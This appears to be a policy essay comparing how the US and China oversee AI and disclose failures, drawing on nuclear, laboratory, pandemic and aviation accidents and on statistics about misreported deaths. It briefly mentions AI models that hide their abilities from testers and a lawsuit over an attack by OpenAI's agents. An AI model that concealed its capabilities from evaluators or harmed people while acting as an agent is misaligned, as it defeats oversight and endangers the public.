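The government's own safety work has been less visible than Anthropic's voting rules. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for federal officials to examine advanced models before release. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) credited the order with creating the basic structure of a workable system but regretted that it made nothing mandatory. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft and answers public comments, and people can challenge the final rule in court.

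The administration finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that officials had not disclosed the contents, the participating companies or the legal basis, and had acted without congressional oversight. Protect Democracy is a campaigning organization and a party to the case, but readers can confirm that the framework is unpublished without relying on the group's opinions.

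The lawsuit has produced little so far. The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) found that they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the identity of the government's "trusted partners", the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse. On October 30, officials replied that they had found 30 relevant records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that they refused despite a September agreement with the group.

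Officials withheld the seven-page framework under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal communications. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing test questions about biological weapons would help terrorists and companies that wanted to cheat. There seems to be much less reason to hide which law authorizes the tests or what happens when a model fails one.

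Secrecy also makes the tests more likely to fail. If the framework doesn't account for models that hide their abilities from testers, an outside researcher who read it might quickly notice. But only officials and the companies they choose to tell can now look for such mistakes. China published a draft of its generative AI rules in 2023 and invited comments, so on this narrow point an authoritarian government has been more open than the American one.

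### Withdrawing a model by export control

The government has also shown it can stop a model quickly. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders can't tell which models it covers.

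This weakens the claim that only a strong central state can take a model offline overnight, but it also shows the risk of doing so with little explanation. The libertarian R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a fellow there, as saying that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Allen added that the administration had already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

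Executives who believe that officials punish companies they dislike will hesitate to report a fault that officials could use as an excuse. Local officials in China hide bad news from Beijing for much the same reason. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only for four kinds of risk, after independent testing, and with protection against political favoritism. Such protection would benefit Anthropic, but it would also benefit the public, because companies are more likely to admit faults to a regulator they consider fair.

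### Whether democracies will stay democratic

Rice's argument also assumes that today's democracies will still be democracies when the worst accidents happen. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that they may not be. He cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study that found only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once such a decline begins.

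He argues that elites historically shared power when they needed ordinary people. Governments needed soldiers and taxes for their wars, and often extended the vote in return. Employers needed educated workers, who could bargain. If AI can fight and work in people's place, rulers will have less reason to care what people want. Von Knebel considers the automation of labor and rising inequality the greatest threats. He also expects AI to help autocrats process information, a traditional weakness of theirs that Farrell and colleagues expected AI to make worse.

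A government that didn't depend on its people would have less to fear from public anger after an AI accident, even if it still held elections. Sen saw this fear as the incentive behind famine prevention. With less of it, a government would have less reason to disclose accidents and correct their causes.

History does not fit the theory perfectly. Americans kept the vote after the United States ended conscription in 1973, and the backsliding in von Knebel's figures also has causes other than automation. But American institutions have already weakened, on V-Dem's measures. A democracy can get worse at correcting errors without becoming a dictatorship, if a president ignores subpoenas or a company becomes so important that no official will confront it.

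### Who can still act independently

The best counterargument is that control of American AI is concentrated but still divided. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers and staff, and each has a reason to publicize the others' failures. States can act without the president's permission. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for frontier AI, and California is suing OpenAI over an attack by its agents. Federal courts can rule against the president, and Protect Democracy can still ask a judge to order the framework's release.

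Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A Democratic committee chair could demand the seven pages that officials refused to give Protect Democracy, and the president could not dismiss the chair for asking.

China also has rival AI companies, so competition alone does not distinguish the two systems. Chinese citizens can even request government records. But China has no court, legislature or provincial government that can defy the party's leaders and survive. Having such institutions is a real advantage for the United States, even when they work badly.

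Independent courts could stop a president from abusing a licensing system, but they could also stop Congress from restricting a dangerous model that anyone can download. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulate open-weight models.

### If one company or agency pulls ahead

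The reply is strongest while the leading companies have similar capabilities, as they do today. When one finds a strange new failure, its rivals can soon look for it in their own models. But if one company gets AI to do most of its AI research well before the others do, its lead could grow quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

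Rivals would then have no comparable model in which to find the same faults. State regulators could still demand reports and sue, but they might need the leading company's own AI to understand the evidence. Amodei has proposed that anyone facing government action should have AI at least as capable as the government's. Inspectors would likewise need AI at least as capable as that of the companies they inspect. Courts could still order a company to shut down its data centers, but the executive branch would have to enforce the order, and a president who depended on that company for military power might not do so.

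A classified government project that pulled ahead would be worse for disclosure. Its tests would be secret by default, state officials would have no access, judges would tend to defer to national security claims, and reporters would depend on leakers who risked prison. A single national project would end the race among American companies, but it would also remove competitors who might notice its mistakes. Congress would be the main remaining check, because it controls the project's funding and a few of its members receive briefings.

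Even then, an American leader would face more obstacles to hiding an accident than a Chinese one. But those obstacles would be weakest when the AI was most powerful and an accident could do the most harm. Outside evaluators with an employee's access, which Anthropic has begun to accept, would help because they are witnesses the company can't replace with AI. Congress would have to require this access before one company or agency gets far ahead, because after that it would have less reason to agree.

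## Past technological disasters under both kinds of government

Rice assumes that democracies expose their failures and that the Chinese authorities hide theirs. Nuclear reactors, germ laboratories and airliners have all failed under both kinds of government, so their accidents offer a way to check this. Comparisons are fairest within one technology, because a burning reactor is harder to hide than an infected lab worker in any country. For each case, the tables show when insiders first had warning of the fault, when it did harm, when the public found out, and what changed afterwards.

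### Nuclear power

| Accident | Insiders' warning | Harm | When the public found out | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States | September 1977, a similar failure in Ohio | March 28, 1979: a partial meltdown with a very small release of radiation | The same morning | Better operator training and a new industry inspection body |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union | November 1975, an accident near Leningrad; 1983, discovery of a flaw in the control rods | April 26, 1986: an explosion that spread radiation across Europe | Two days later; the control-rod flaw in 1987 | New rods, faster shutdown and different fuel |
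| Fukushima, Japan | 2008, the company's own estimate of a huge tsunami | March 11, 2011: three meltdowns and about 150,000 evacuees | The same day; confirmation of the meltdowns in May | A new regulator and stricter rules |

The Soviet RBMK reactor at Chernobyl had two faults that made each other worse. When more of the cooling water in its core turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up. The rods that operators lowered to stop the reaction had graphite sections beneath the absorbing material. As a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up at first. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and on the night of the accident nearly all of them were raised. An operator pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40, and three seconds later alarms showed the power surging.

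Soviet engineers already knew about both faults. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the UN's nuclear agency, reprinted a Soviet commission's review of the records. After an RBMK near Leningrad released radiation in 1975, officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. The experts who studied the accident understood that the design was at fault and recommended work on a faster shutdown system, but nobody told the operators of the other RBMK plants the real causes. In late 1983, engineers discovered the flaw in the rods while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other at Chernobyl, where it later exploded.

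Secrecy explains only part of the failure. According to the website Forgotten Chernobyl, operators at Ignalina described the rod problem in a February 1984 letter to Moscow and several other plants, including Chernobyl. The chief designer also wrote to the plants and promised changes, but never made them. Apparently many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group concluded that the Soviet Union had no independent regulator able to resist the pressure to produce electricity. It still faulted the operators, who had changed a test procedure on the spot without approval.

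Americans had ignored warnings too. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake 18 months earlier, but their reactor was running at only 9% power and suffered no serious damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that three people had then spotted the danger: an engineer at the manufacturer, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another power company. Nobody passed their warnings on to the companies that ran the reactors. An NRC inspector also spent five months trying to interest his superiors in the Ohio incident. He then went directly to two of the agency's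 commissioners, who took him seriously, but that was a week before the accident.

So insiders in each country knew enough to prevent its accident, but the results were very different. Three Mile Island released at most 17 curies of radioactive iodine, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling system, and the President's Commission expected few or no extra cancer deaths. Estimates of early deaths from Chernobyl range from hundreds to tens of thousands, according to *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*.

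Part of the difference was that the American reactor sat inside a strong containment building and Chernobyl's did not. The Soviet commission thought there was too little research to know how much such a building would have helped at Chernobyl, where the explosion was much more violent. In the 1970s, Finland bought Soviet reactors of another type for its Loviisa plant and insisted on adding a containment building and Western control systems. The Soviet Union was then building that type at home without full containment. This is good evidence that a democracy sometimes does more to prevent accidents, although Finland was also richer and could buy the parts from Western companies.

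The two governments differed most in what they told people. At Three Mile Island, a Harrisburg radio station learned of the accident from its traffic reporter at about 8 a.m., four hours after it began and before any official notice (Associated Press, 2019). According to the Patriot's *Radiation* (1979), officials said at 9 a.m. that there was no leak, then corrected this at 10, saying there was a little one. A day later the power company conceded that it was "not just a little thing".

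After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet power ministry reported in a document signed by Makukhin that health officials saw no need to evacuate the nearby city. Residents were told nothing for about 36 hours, until the evacuation began, according to a timeline published by Cal State LA. On April 28, Swedish monitors detected the radiation, the Politburo agreed to issue a press announcement (National Security Archive), and Soviet television broadcast a 14-second statement. Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* attributes the broadcast to growing foreign pressure.

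Soviet leaders took much longer to admit the cause. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) contains documents showing that the head of the investigation told the Politburo in July 1986 that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". The next month, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken the rules. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the first international report largely accepted this account. Some Western analysts then found that the published figures could not explain such a powerful explosion, and suggested that the control rods had added to it. Soviet experts acknowledged this effect at another conference in 1987. That same year, a Soviet court sentenced three of the plant's managers to ten years in labor camps.

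Yet the Soviet Union quickly began correcting its reactors' design, even while telling the world that the operators were to blame for the accident. Within a month and a half, officials had set out the main technical measures, including extra absorbers in the core and limits on how far operators could raise the rods. Engineers later cut the rods' insertion time to 12 seconds and added an emergency system that acted within 2.5 seconds.

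The American reforms went further into how companies ran their plants. The President's Commission reported within seven months, and power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's reactors. In an NRC transcript, its directors admitted to the regulator that the industry had equated following the rules with being safe. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, called the success of this self-regulation surprising. The book's title suggests that companies cooperated because another accident anywhere would hurt them all. According to Camacho, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, all American utilities with nuclear plants now belong to the institute, and the country has not had a nuclear accident since. However, several reactor startups are reluctant to join. Congress also never adopted the President's Commission's proposal to replace the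 NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

The Soviet Union had access to the details of the Three Mile Island accident but did not act on them. The head of the UN's nuclear agency wrote in 1992 that Chernobyl had shown this failure, particularly in training operators and learning from earlier incidents. This is a reason to doubt that an American lead in AI would let Chinese engineers learn from American failures. Publishing the details makes that possible, but a government that thinks its own system is safe may ignore them.

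Fukushima shows how badly a democracy can fail at prevention. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami there might reach 15.7 meters, but the plant could withstand only about 6. TEPCO did not build a higher wall, and it gave the regulator the figure only four days before the real tsunami. Earlier, in 2000, a former inspector had told the government that TEPCO had hidden cracks in its reactors. Officials gave the company his name and took two years to make the matter public.

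Japan's parliament appointed an independent inquiry, which in 2012 called the Fukushima disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the regulators and the power companies. This is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to police. Parliament passed a law in June 2012 to replace both existing nuclear regulators, according to Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*. Japan's free press, courts and elections did not end this capture until three reactors had melted down. But the inquiry could question powerful people and publish findings that embarrassed them, and the Soviet Union had no such body in 1986.

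### Germs that escaped from laboratories

| Accident | Insiders' warning | Harm | When the public found out | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | The military knew soon after the leak | At least 66 deaths from anthrax | Reports abroad that autumn; Russia's president admitted it in 1992 | No public account at the time; the weapons program continued |
| Beijing, 2004 | Unclear | Nine SARS infections and one death | About four weeks after the first patient fell ill | Laboratory closed and officials disciplined |
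| Atlanta, United States, 2014 | 2006, an earlier mistake at the same laboratory | Dozens of workers possibly exposed to anthrax; none fell ill | Within a week of discovery | Laboratory closed and shipments of dangerous germs halted |
| Dugway, Utah, 2015 | Unclear | Live anthrax sent to almost 200 laboratories; nobody fell ill | Five days after discovery | Shipments halted and new rules for killing samples |

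In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons program, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started up without replacing it. The military's secrecy probably caused some of the deaths. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military told nobody, not even local health authorities, who might have saved more people if they had known what they were treating.

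Soviet and Russian officials argued for ten years that victims of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had eaten diseased meat or caught the disease naturally, as The Moscow Times reported. This explanation persuaded some foreign experts, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found it plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues interviewed victims' families in the city, according to Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak. The KGB had confiscated medical records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples that also indicated victims had inhaled spores.

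The Sverdlovsk accident is an extreme case because the Soviet Union was secretly breaking a treaty against biological weapons. A democracy with an illegal weapons program would also have a strong reason to lie. The 2004 accident in Beijing and the 2014 accident in Atlanta make a better comparison, since both began when scientists moved germs they wrongly believed dead from a secure laboratory to a less secure one.

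China handled the Beijing accident fairly openly. The health ministry announced the outbreak, worked with the World Health Organization (WHO) and disciplined the head of its disease control center. The government had embarrassed itself a year earlier by hiding the first SARS epidemic, and its leaders evidently wanted to avoid a repeat. An authoritarian government can therefore disclose an accident when its leaders see an advantage in it, but the early weeks of Covid suggest that China's openness did not last.

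The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta published its own investigation within a month. It admitted that the same laboratory had mistakenly sent live anthrax to outsiders in 2006, and that other staff had taken six weeks to tell the agency's leaders about a contaminated sample of bird flu. That was good disclosure, but the Army did not check whether it was making the same mistake. Its Dugway site had been shipping live anthrax for more than a decade, and continued for nearly a year after the CDC's scandal, until a private laboratory in Maryland found that its supposedly dead sample could grow.

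### The first weeks in Wuhan

In Wuhan, doctors and officials learned about the new disease much faster than the public did.

| Date | What doctors or officials knew | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2019 | A hospital doctor reported unusual pneumonia, and a company in Guangzhou had decoded most of a new virus resembling SARS | Nothing |
| December 30–31 | A test result reading "SARS coronavirus" circulated among doctors | The city announced 27 cases and said it saw no clear sign of spread between people |
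| January 1–3, 2020 | Health officials told laboratories to hand over or destroy samples and not to publish | Police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumors |
| January 5–11 | Several Chinese laboratories had the whole genome | A Shanghai team released the genome on January 11 without permission |
| January 14–15 | The health minister privately told provincial officials that this was the most serious challenge since SARS | The city called the risk of sustained spread between people low |
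| January 20 | | A leading doctor said on television that the virus spread between people |
| January 23 | | The government sealed off Wuhan |

Chinese doctors noticed Covid within weeks of the first known cases, and Chinese scientists identified the virus remarkably quickly, but China failed at disclosure. The eye doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private chat on December 30, and police made him sign a reprimand four days later. He died of Covid in February. The authorities closed a Shanghai laboratory for "rectification" the day after its scientists released the virus's genome, which other countries needed to develop tests.

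Once China's leaders decided to act against COVID-19, they did so on a scale few democracies could match. But researchers led from the University of Southampton later estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February 2020 if it had taken the same measures a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had taken them three weeks earlier. These figures come from a model, but even a much smaller effect would mean the delay did great harm. A government's power to act forcefully protects people less if it learns or admits the truth late.

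The delay is evidence about disclosure whether the virus passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies disagree about which happened, and the question is still open partly because China refused to share some early records. If the virus did come from a laboratory, China would also have failed at prevention and hidden a far more serious accident, but nobody has established that it did.

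American officials also held back information about Covid. In February 2020, President Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, and he later said he had wanted to play it down. Researchers in Seattle asked for permission to test samples from a flu study, then went ahead without it and found that the virus was already spreading locally. Officials told them to stop. *The New York Times* reported the Seattle case within two weeks, and nobody arrested the researchers. But by then the United States had wasted much of the warning it got from China. Prompt disclosure helps a country only if its government is ready to act on it, and Covid death rates do not differ consistently by type of government.

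### Airliners

| Case | Insiders' warning | Harm | When the public found out | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2012–16, problems in Boeing's simulators | October 2018 and March 2019: 346 deaths | About two weeks after the first crash | New software, a 20-month American grounding and a stricter certification law |
| China Eastern flight 5735 | None known | March 21, 2022: 132 deaths | May 2026, from American records | A nationwide safety inspection, but no measures tied to an official cause |

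The 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty one could force the plane into a dive. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, a delay Boeing knew could be catastrophic. In 2016 the company persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees, a relationship similar to the one the Japanese inquiry described.

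After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the existence of MCAS, the flight-control software involved, became public within about two weeks. FAA analysts then estimated that the fault could cause around 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and an Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed four months later. American institutions failed to prevent the second crash even though the fault was public and the regulator had estimated the danger.

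China was right to ground the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did. The decision was also easier for China, because Boeing is an American company and the two countries were in a trade war. Nearly all of the people killed in the plane's two crashes were foreigners, who could not vote in American elections. Regulators in other countries did much to protect foreign passengers by grounding the plane without waiting for the FAA.

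The American correction was slow but thorough. A House committee published Boeing's internal messages, and Congress tightened the certification law in December 2020. Some of Boeing's problems remained, however. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX after workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

China, by contrast, has published no final report on its own worst recent crash, citing national security (Bloomberg, 2026). China Eastern flight 5735 was cruising at 29,000 feet when it dived into a hillside in southern China. In May 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board released its analysis of the flight recorder in response to a public records request. Someone had moved the fuel switches for both engines to off, and the board found no technical fault that would explain the crash, according to Chen and Broderick in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China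 Eastern Crash*. The data also suggest a struggle over the controls. China's aviation regulator has not addressed what caused the dive, CNN's Regan reported.

The crash is a good test of disclosure because similar crashes have happened in democracies, though it tells us little about Chinese aviation safety if a pilot crashed the plane on purpose. Two days after a Germanwings co-pilot flew into the French Alps in 2015, a French prosecutor explained what the co-pilot had done. An Air India jet crashed in June 2025 after its fuel switches moved to cutoff, and Indian investigators published that fact the next month. India has been slow as well, since Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) noted that its final report had still not appeared. But in the Chinese case, it took four years for the public to learn even about the fuel cutoff, and the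 information came from Washington, which had it only because the plane and its engines were American.

China had a poor airline safety record in the 1990s but later went more than 11 years without a fatal airliner crash, until 2022. Its regulator had adopted international standards and worked closely with American experts. An authoritarian government can thus be very good at preventing accidents, at least in an industry where foreigners have already learned from earlier ones and can inspect the results.

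### Where the difference lies

These cases give little support to the idea that democracies generally prevent more accidents. Insiders had warning 18 months before Three Mile Island, three years before Fukushima, eight years before the Atlanta accident and at least six years before the first 737 MAX crash. Soviet experts had more than ten years' warning before Chernobyl, counting from the Leningrad accident, or more than two, counting from the discovery of the rod flaw. In nearly all of these cases, somebody understood the danger but lacked the power to make others act. Managers didn't want to spend the money, or regulators trusted the company, and both can happen under either form of government.

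The two kinds of government differed greatly in how quickly they disclosed causes. The public had a reasonably accurate explanation within about two weeks for the 737 MAX, a month for Atlanta, seven months for Three Mile Island and 16 months for Fukushima. Soviet experts took about a year and a half to admit the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods, and it was 13 years before a Russian president admitted the cause at Sverdlovsk. China has still not explained the China Eastern crash. The 2004 Beijing outbreak is the exception among the authoritarian cases. Overall, the record strongly supports Rice's claim that open societies bring failures to light, even though the first official statement in a democracy was often false or incomplete.

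However, her example of how it happens is too narrow. Congress and national reporters mattered, above all in the Boeing case, but so did a traffic reporter, a private laboratory in Maryland, a parliamentary inquiry and a public records law. The people responsible for the accidents did not control any of these.

The two kinds of government are harder to compare on how well they fix problems after an accident. The Soviet Union decided on its main reactor fixes within six weeks, while Boeing and the FAA took 20 months to return the 737 MAX to service in the United States. Democracies seem to have done better at changing the organizations behind an accident, as with the new Japanese regulator and the American inspection institute. Public knowledge of the cause probably helped, since it is hard to demand a new regulator when the government has blamed the workers. But these reforms can only prevent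 repeat accidents, and sometimes, as with the 737 MAX, they come only after a second one.

### The accidents nobody hears about

All of these comparisons have a selection problem, because a perfectly hidden accident leaves no case to study. The Soviet announcement about Chernobyl was the country's first official disclosure of a nuclear accident, according to a newspaper report at the time, *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, but the country had had earlier accidents. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak weapons plant in the Urals and forced some 10,000 people from their homes. The Soviet government did not acknowledge it until 1989. The CIA had learned of it within a few years and also kept quiet.

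Suppose two countries each have 20 serious accidents in a decade. Reporters and inspectors uncover 18 of them in the open country, but only 8 become known in the closed one. Anyone counting known accidents would wrongly conclude that the closed country was more than twice as safe.

Secrecy can also make authoritarian governments look worse than they are. The accidents they fail to hide tend to be the biggest ones, or those that leave evidence abroad. Swedish monitors detected Chernobyl, Covid spread to other countries, and American investigators had data from the China Eastern crash. If the eight known accidents in the closed country are its eight worst, its accidents will look deadlier on average than they are, and its officials will look worse at hiding them. A fault that engineers found and quietly fixed would not appear in the record.

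Democracies have also concealed accidents. A fire at Britain's Windscale reactor in October 1957 spread radiation over nearby farms. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full inquiry report secret, and it did not come out until 1988. Like Mayak, Windscale made material for nuclear weapons, and military secrecy weakens disclosure under any government. Still, the British public knew about the fire within days, while people outside the Soviet Union had to wait until 1976 for an exiled scientist to describe the Mayak explosion in print.

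How officials responded to a particular accident is better evidence than the number of known disasters, because later documents and witnesses can show what they knew and when. But this evidence is available only if the accident becomes known. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl, but a faulty AI model running on its developer's own computers may leave nothing for other countries to detect.

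## What statistics show about regime type and accidents

Anyone who compares famous disasters has to choose which ones to include. Statistical studies partly avoid this problem by comparing dozens of countries, including those that had no famous disaster. But they depend on counts of accidents and deaths, and most of those counts come from governments.

### Reporting bias

Suppose an open country and a secretive one each have 100 serious accidents in a year, and the first reports 90 of them while the second reports 40. The secretive country would appear to have 56% fewer accidents. If it kept reporting 40% of its accidents, it could have 225 in a year before its reported total reached the open country's 90.

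Reporting bias can also make an improving safety record look worse. If the open country cuts its accidents from 100 to 96 but raises its reporting rate from 90% to 95%, its published total rises from 90 to 91. Similarly, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that countries better prepared for the pandemic recorded their Covid infections and deaths more completely, which made them look worse beside countries that had missed more of theirs.

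Researchers can get around the bias if they have a second measurement that the government doesn't control. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez used satellite images of light at night, which usually increases as places get richer. He compared this light with official growth figures in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 4% might be reported as 5.4%.

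Martínez checked many differences that could make growth in autocracies produce less light, such as building more factories and fewer street lamps. None explained the gap, which was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate. This evidence is about growth, not accidents, but a government that inflates its growth figures to look successful has much the same reason to underreport accidents.

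### Deaths in natural disasters

The number of people an earthquake kills depends a lot on whether officials made builders follow a safety code, and no government can control how often earthquakes happen. Earthquake deaths are therefore a fair test of prevention, even though earthquakes are not accidents.

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared natural disasters in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. He estimated that a country of 100 million people would have about 940 disaster deaths a year if its average income was $2,000, and about 180 if it was $14,000. Democracies and countries with less inequality also had fewer deaths. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012) reports that later work also linked low corruption to fewer deaths.

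Democratic countries also tend to be rich, fairly equal and honestly run, so it is hard to tell from these results which of these traits saves lives. Two earthquakes in early 2010 show how much traits other than democracy can matter. Haiti and Chile both had elected governments, but Haiti's magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people, while Chile's magnitude 8.8 earthquake killed about 500. Haiti's was deadlier partly because it struck close to the capital, but Chile was also much richer and had enforced strict building codes for decades.

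In *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011) studied earthquake deaths from 1960 to 2005, adjusting for each earthquake's strength and location. Fewer people died in countries where earthquakes are common, presumably because governments there have more reason to enforce building codes. Poor countries responded less to the danger. Deaths were higher in corrupt countries, in young democracies compared with old ones, and in autocracies whose ruling parties had few settled rules for promotion and succession.

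These findings suggest that a simple contrast between democracy and autocracy is too crude. The United States is an old democracy. The Chinese Communist Party is one of the most institutionalized ruling parties in the world, although Xi weakened its succession rules in 2018 by having the two-term limit on the presidency removed. Each country therefore belongs to the safer part of its own category, and the findings do not show which of the two would be better at preventing accidents.

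### Covid and the missing deaths

Early in the pandemic, several studies found that autocracies had lost fewer people to Covid than democracies, which seemed to support the case for strong central control. Those studies relied on official Covid deaths. Later studies used excess deaths, which are total deaths minus the number expected from earlier years. This measure includes Covid deaths even when officials leave Covid off the death certificate.

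*Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) compares the two measures across most of the world, using estimates by *The Economist*. The table shows averages per 100,000 people up to September 2021, and its bottom row is the sum of the two above it.

| | 91 more democratic countries | 81 more autocratic countries |
|---|---|---|
| Official Covid deaths | 116 | 39 |
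| Excess deaths missing from the official count | 51 | 152 |
| All excess deaths | 167 | 191 |

Democracies look three times as deadly as autocracies in official figures, but autocracies look slightly worse once unreported deaths are included. After adjusting for income, age and other differences, Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear difference in excess deaths, but democracies still reported deaths more completely. The highest possible democracy score was associated with about 150 fewer unreported deaths per 100,000 people than the lowest.

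Knutsen and Kolvani acknowledge a flaw in their data. Many countries do not publish reliable death records, so *The Economist* estimated their deaths with a model that used 121 indicators. A few of these were democracy scores, some from V-Dem, which also supplied Knutsen and Kolvani's measure of democracy. Part of the pattern could therefore come from the model.

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, largely avoided this problem by focusing on 93 countries that reported their total deaths. From March 2020 to December 2021, the most autocratic countries left out 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic ones. Neumayer and Plümper also found weak evidence that democracies had fewer excess deaths.

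That last result may partly reflect Neumayer and Plümper's method. They adjusted for recorded infections, which governments can also understate. A government that hides infections will seem to have lost unusually many people for an outbreak of its size, so autocracies may look worse than they were. They also adjusted for vaccination and lockdowns, which Knutsen and Kolvani deliberately left out because the type of government may influence both. Neumayer and Plümper's sample has few poor countries, which tend to be less democratic.

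Governments can undercount deaths without lying. Peru at first counted only people who had tested positive, and it had too few tests. When the government widened its definition, the official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764, close to independent estimates. Belarus's undercount is harder to excuse, because its government stopped publishing total deaths in June 2020. Hacked passport records later suggested that excess deaths were about 14 times the official Covid toll. Excess deaths also include people who died because hospitals were full, and the World Health Organization thinks such deaths contributed heavily to the worldwide rise in 2021, according to Down To Earth's *COVID-19*.

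In *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, Karlinsky and Shayo (2026) tried to separate dishonesty from incapacity in governments' reports of Covid deaths. They collected data from 134 countries, including some data that local journalists had obtained through freedom of information laws. Between 45% and 55% of the governments misreported deaths. Together the countries reported 5.08 million Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the true number was about 12.47 million. Limited ability to diagnose and record deaths explained only a small part of the gap.

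Governments that faced fewer checks misreported Covid deaths more. Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions* notes that limits on executive power seemed to matter most, though Karlinsky and Shayo do not claim that these limits caused more honest reporting. Misreporting was also higher in countries that held elections during the pandemic, so leaders who have to face voters may have an extra motive to cheat. However, other work finds that democratic governments with an election ahead reported more truthfully.

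A study published by the Cato Institute compared Russian regions, which share a national government and have similar laws, language and history. How much officials manipulated figures depended on the strength of civil society and the quality of regional institutions. This fits the idea that officials are more honest when other people can check their figures, even under an authoritarian president.

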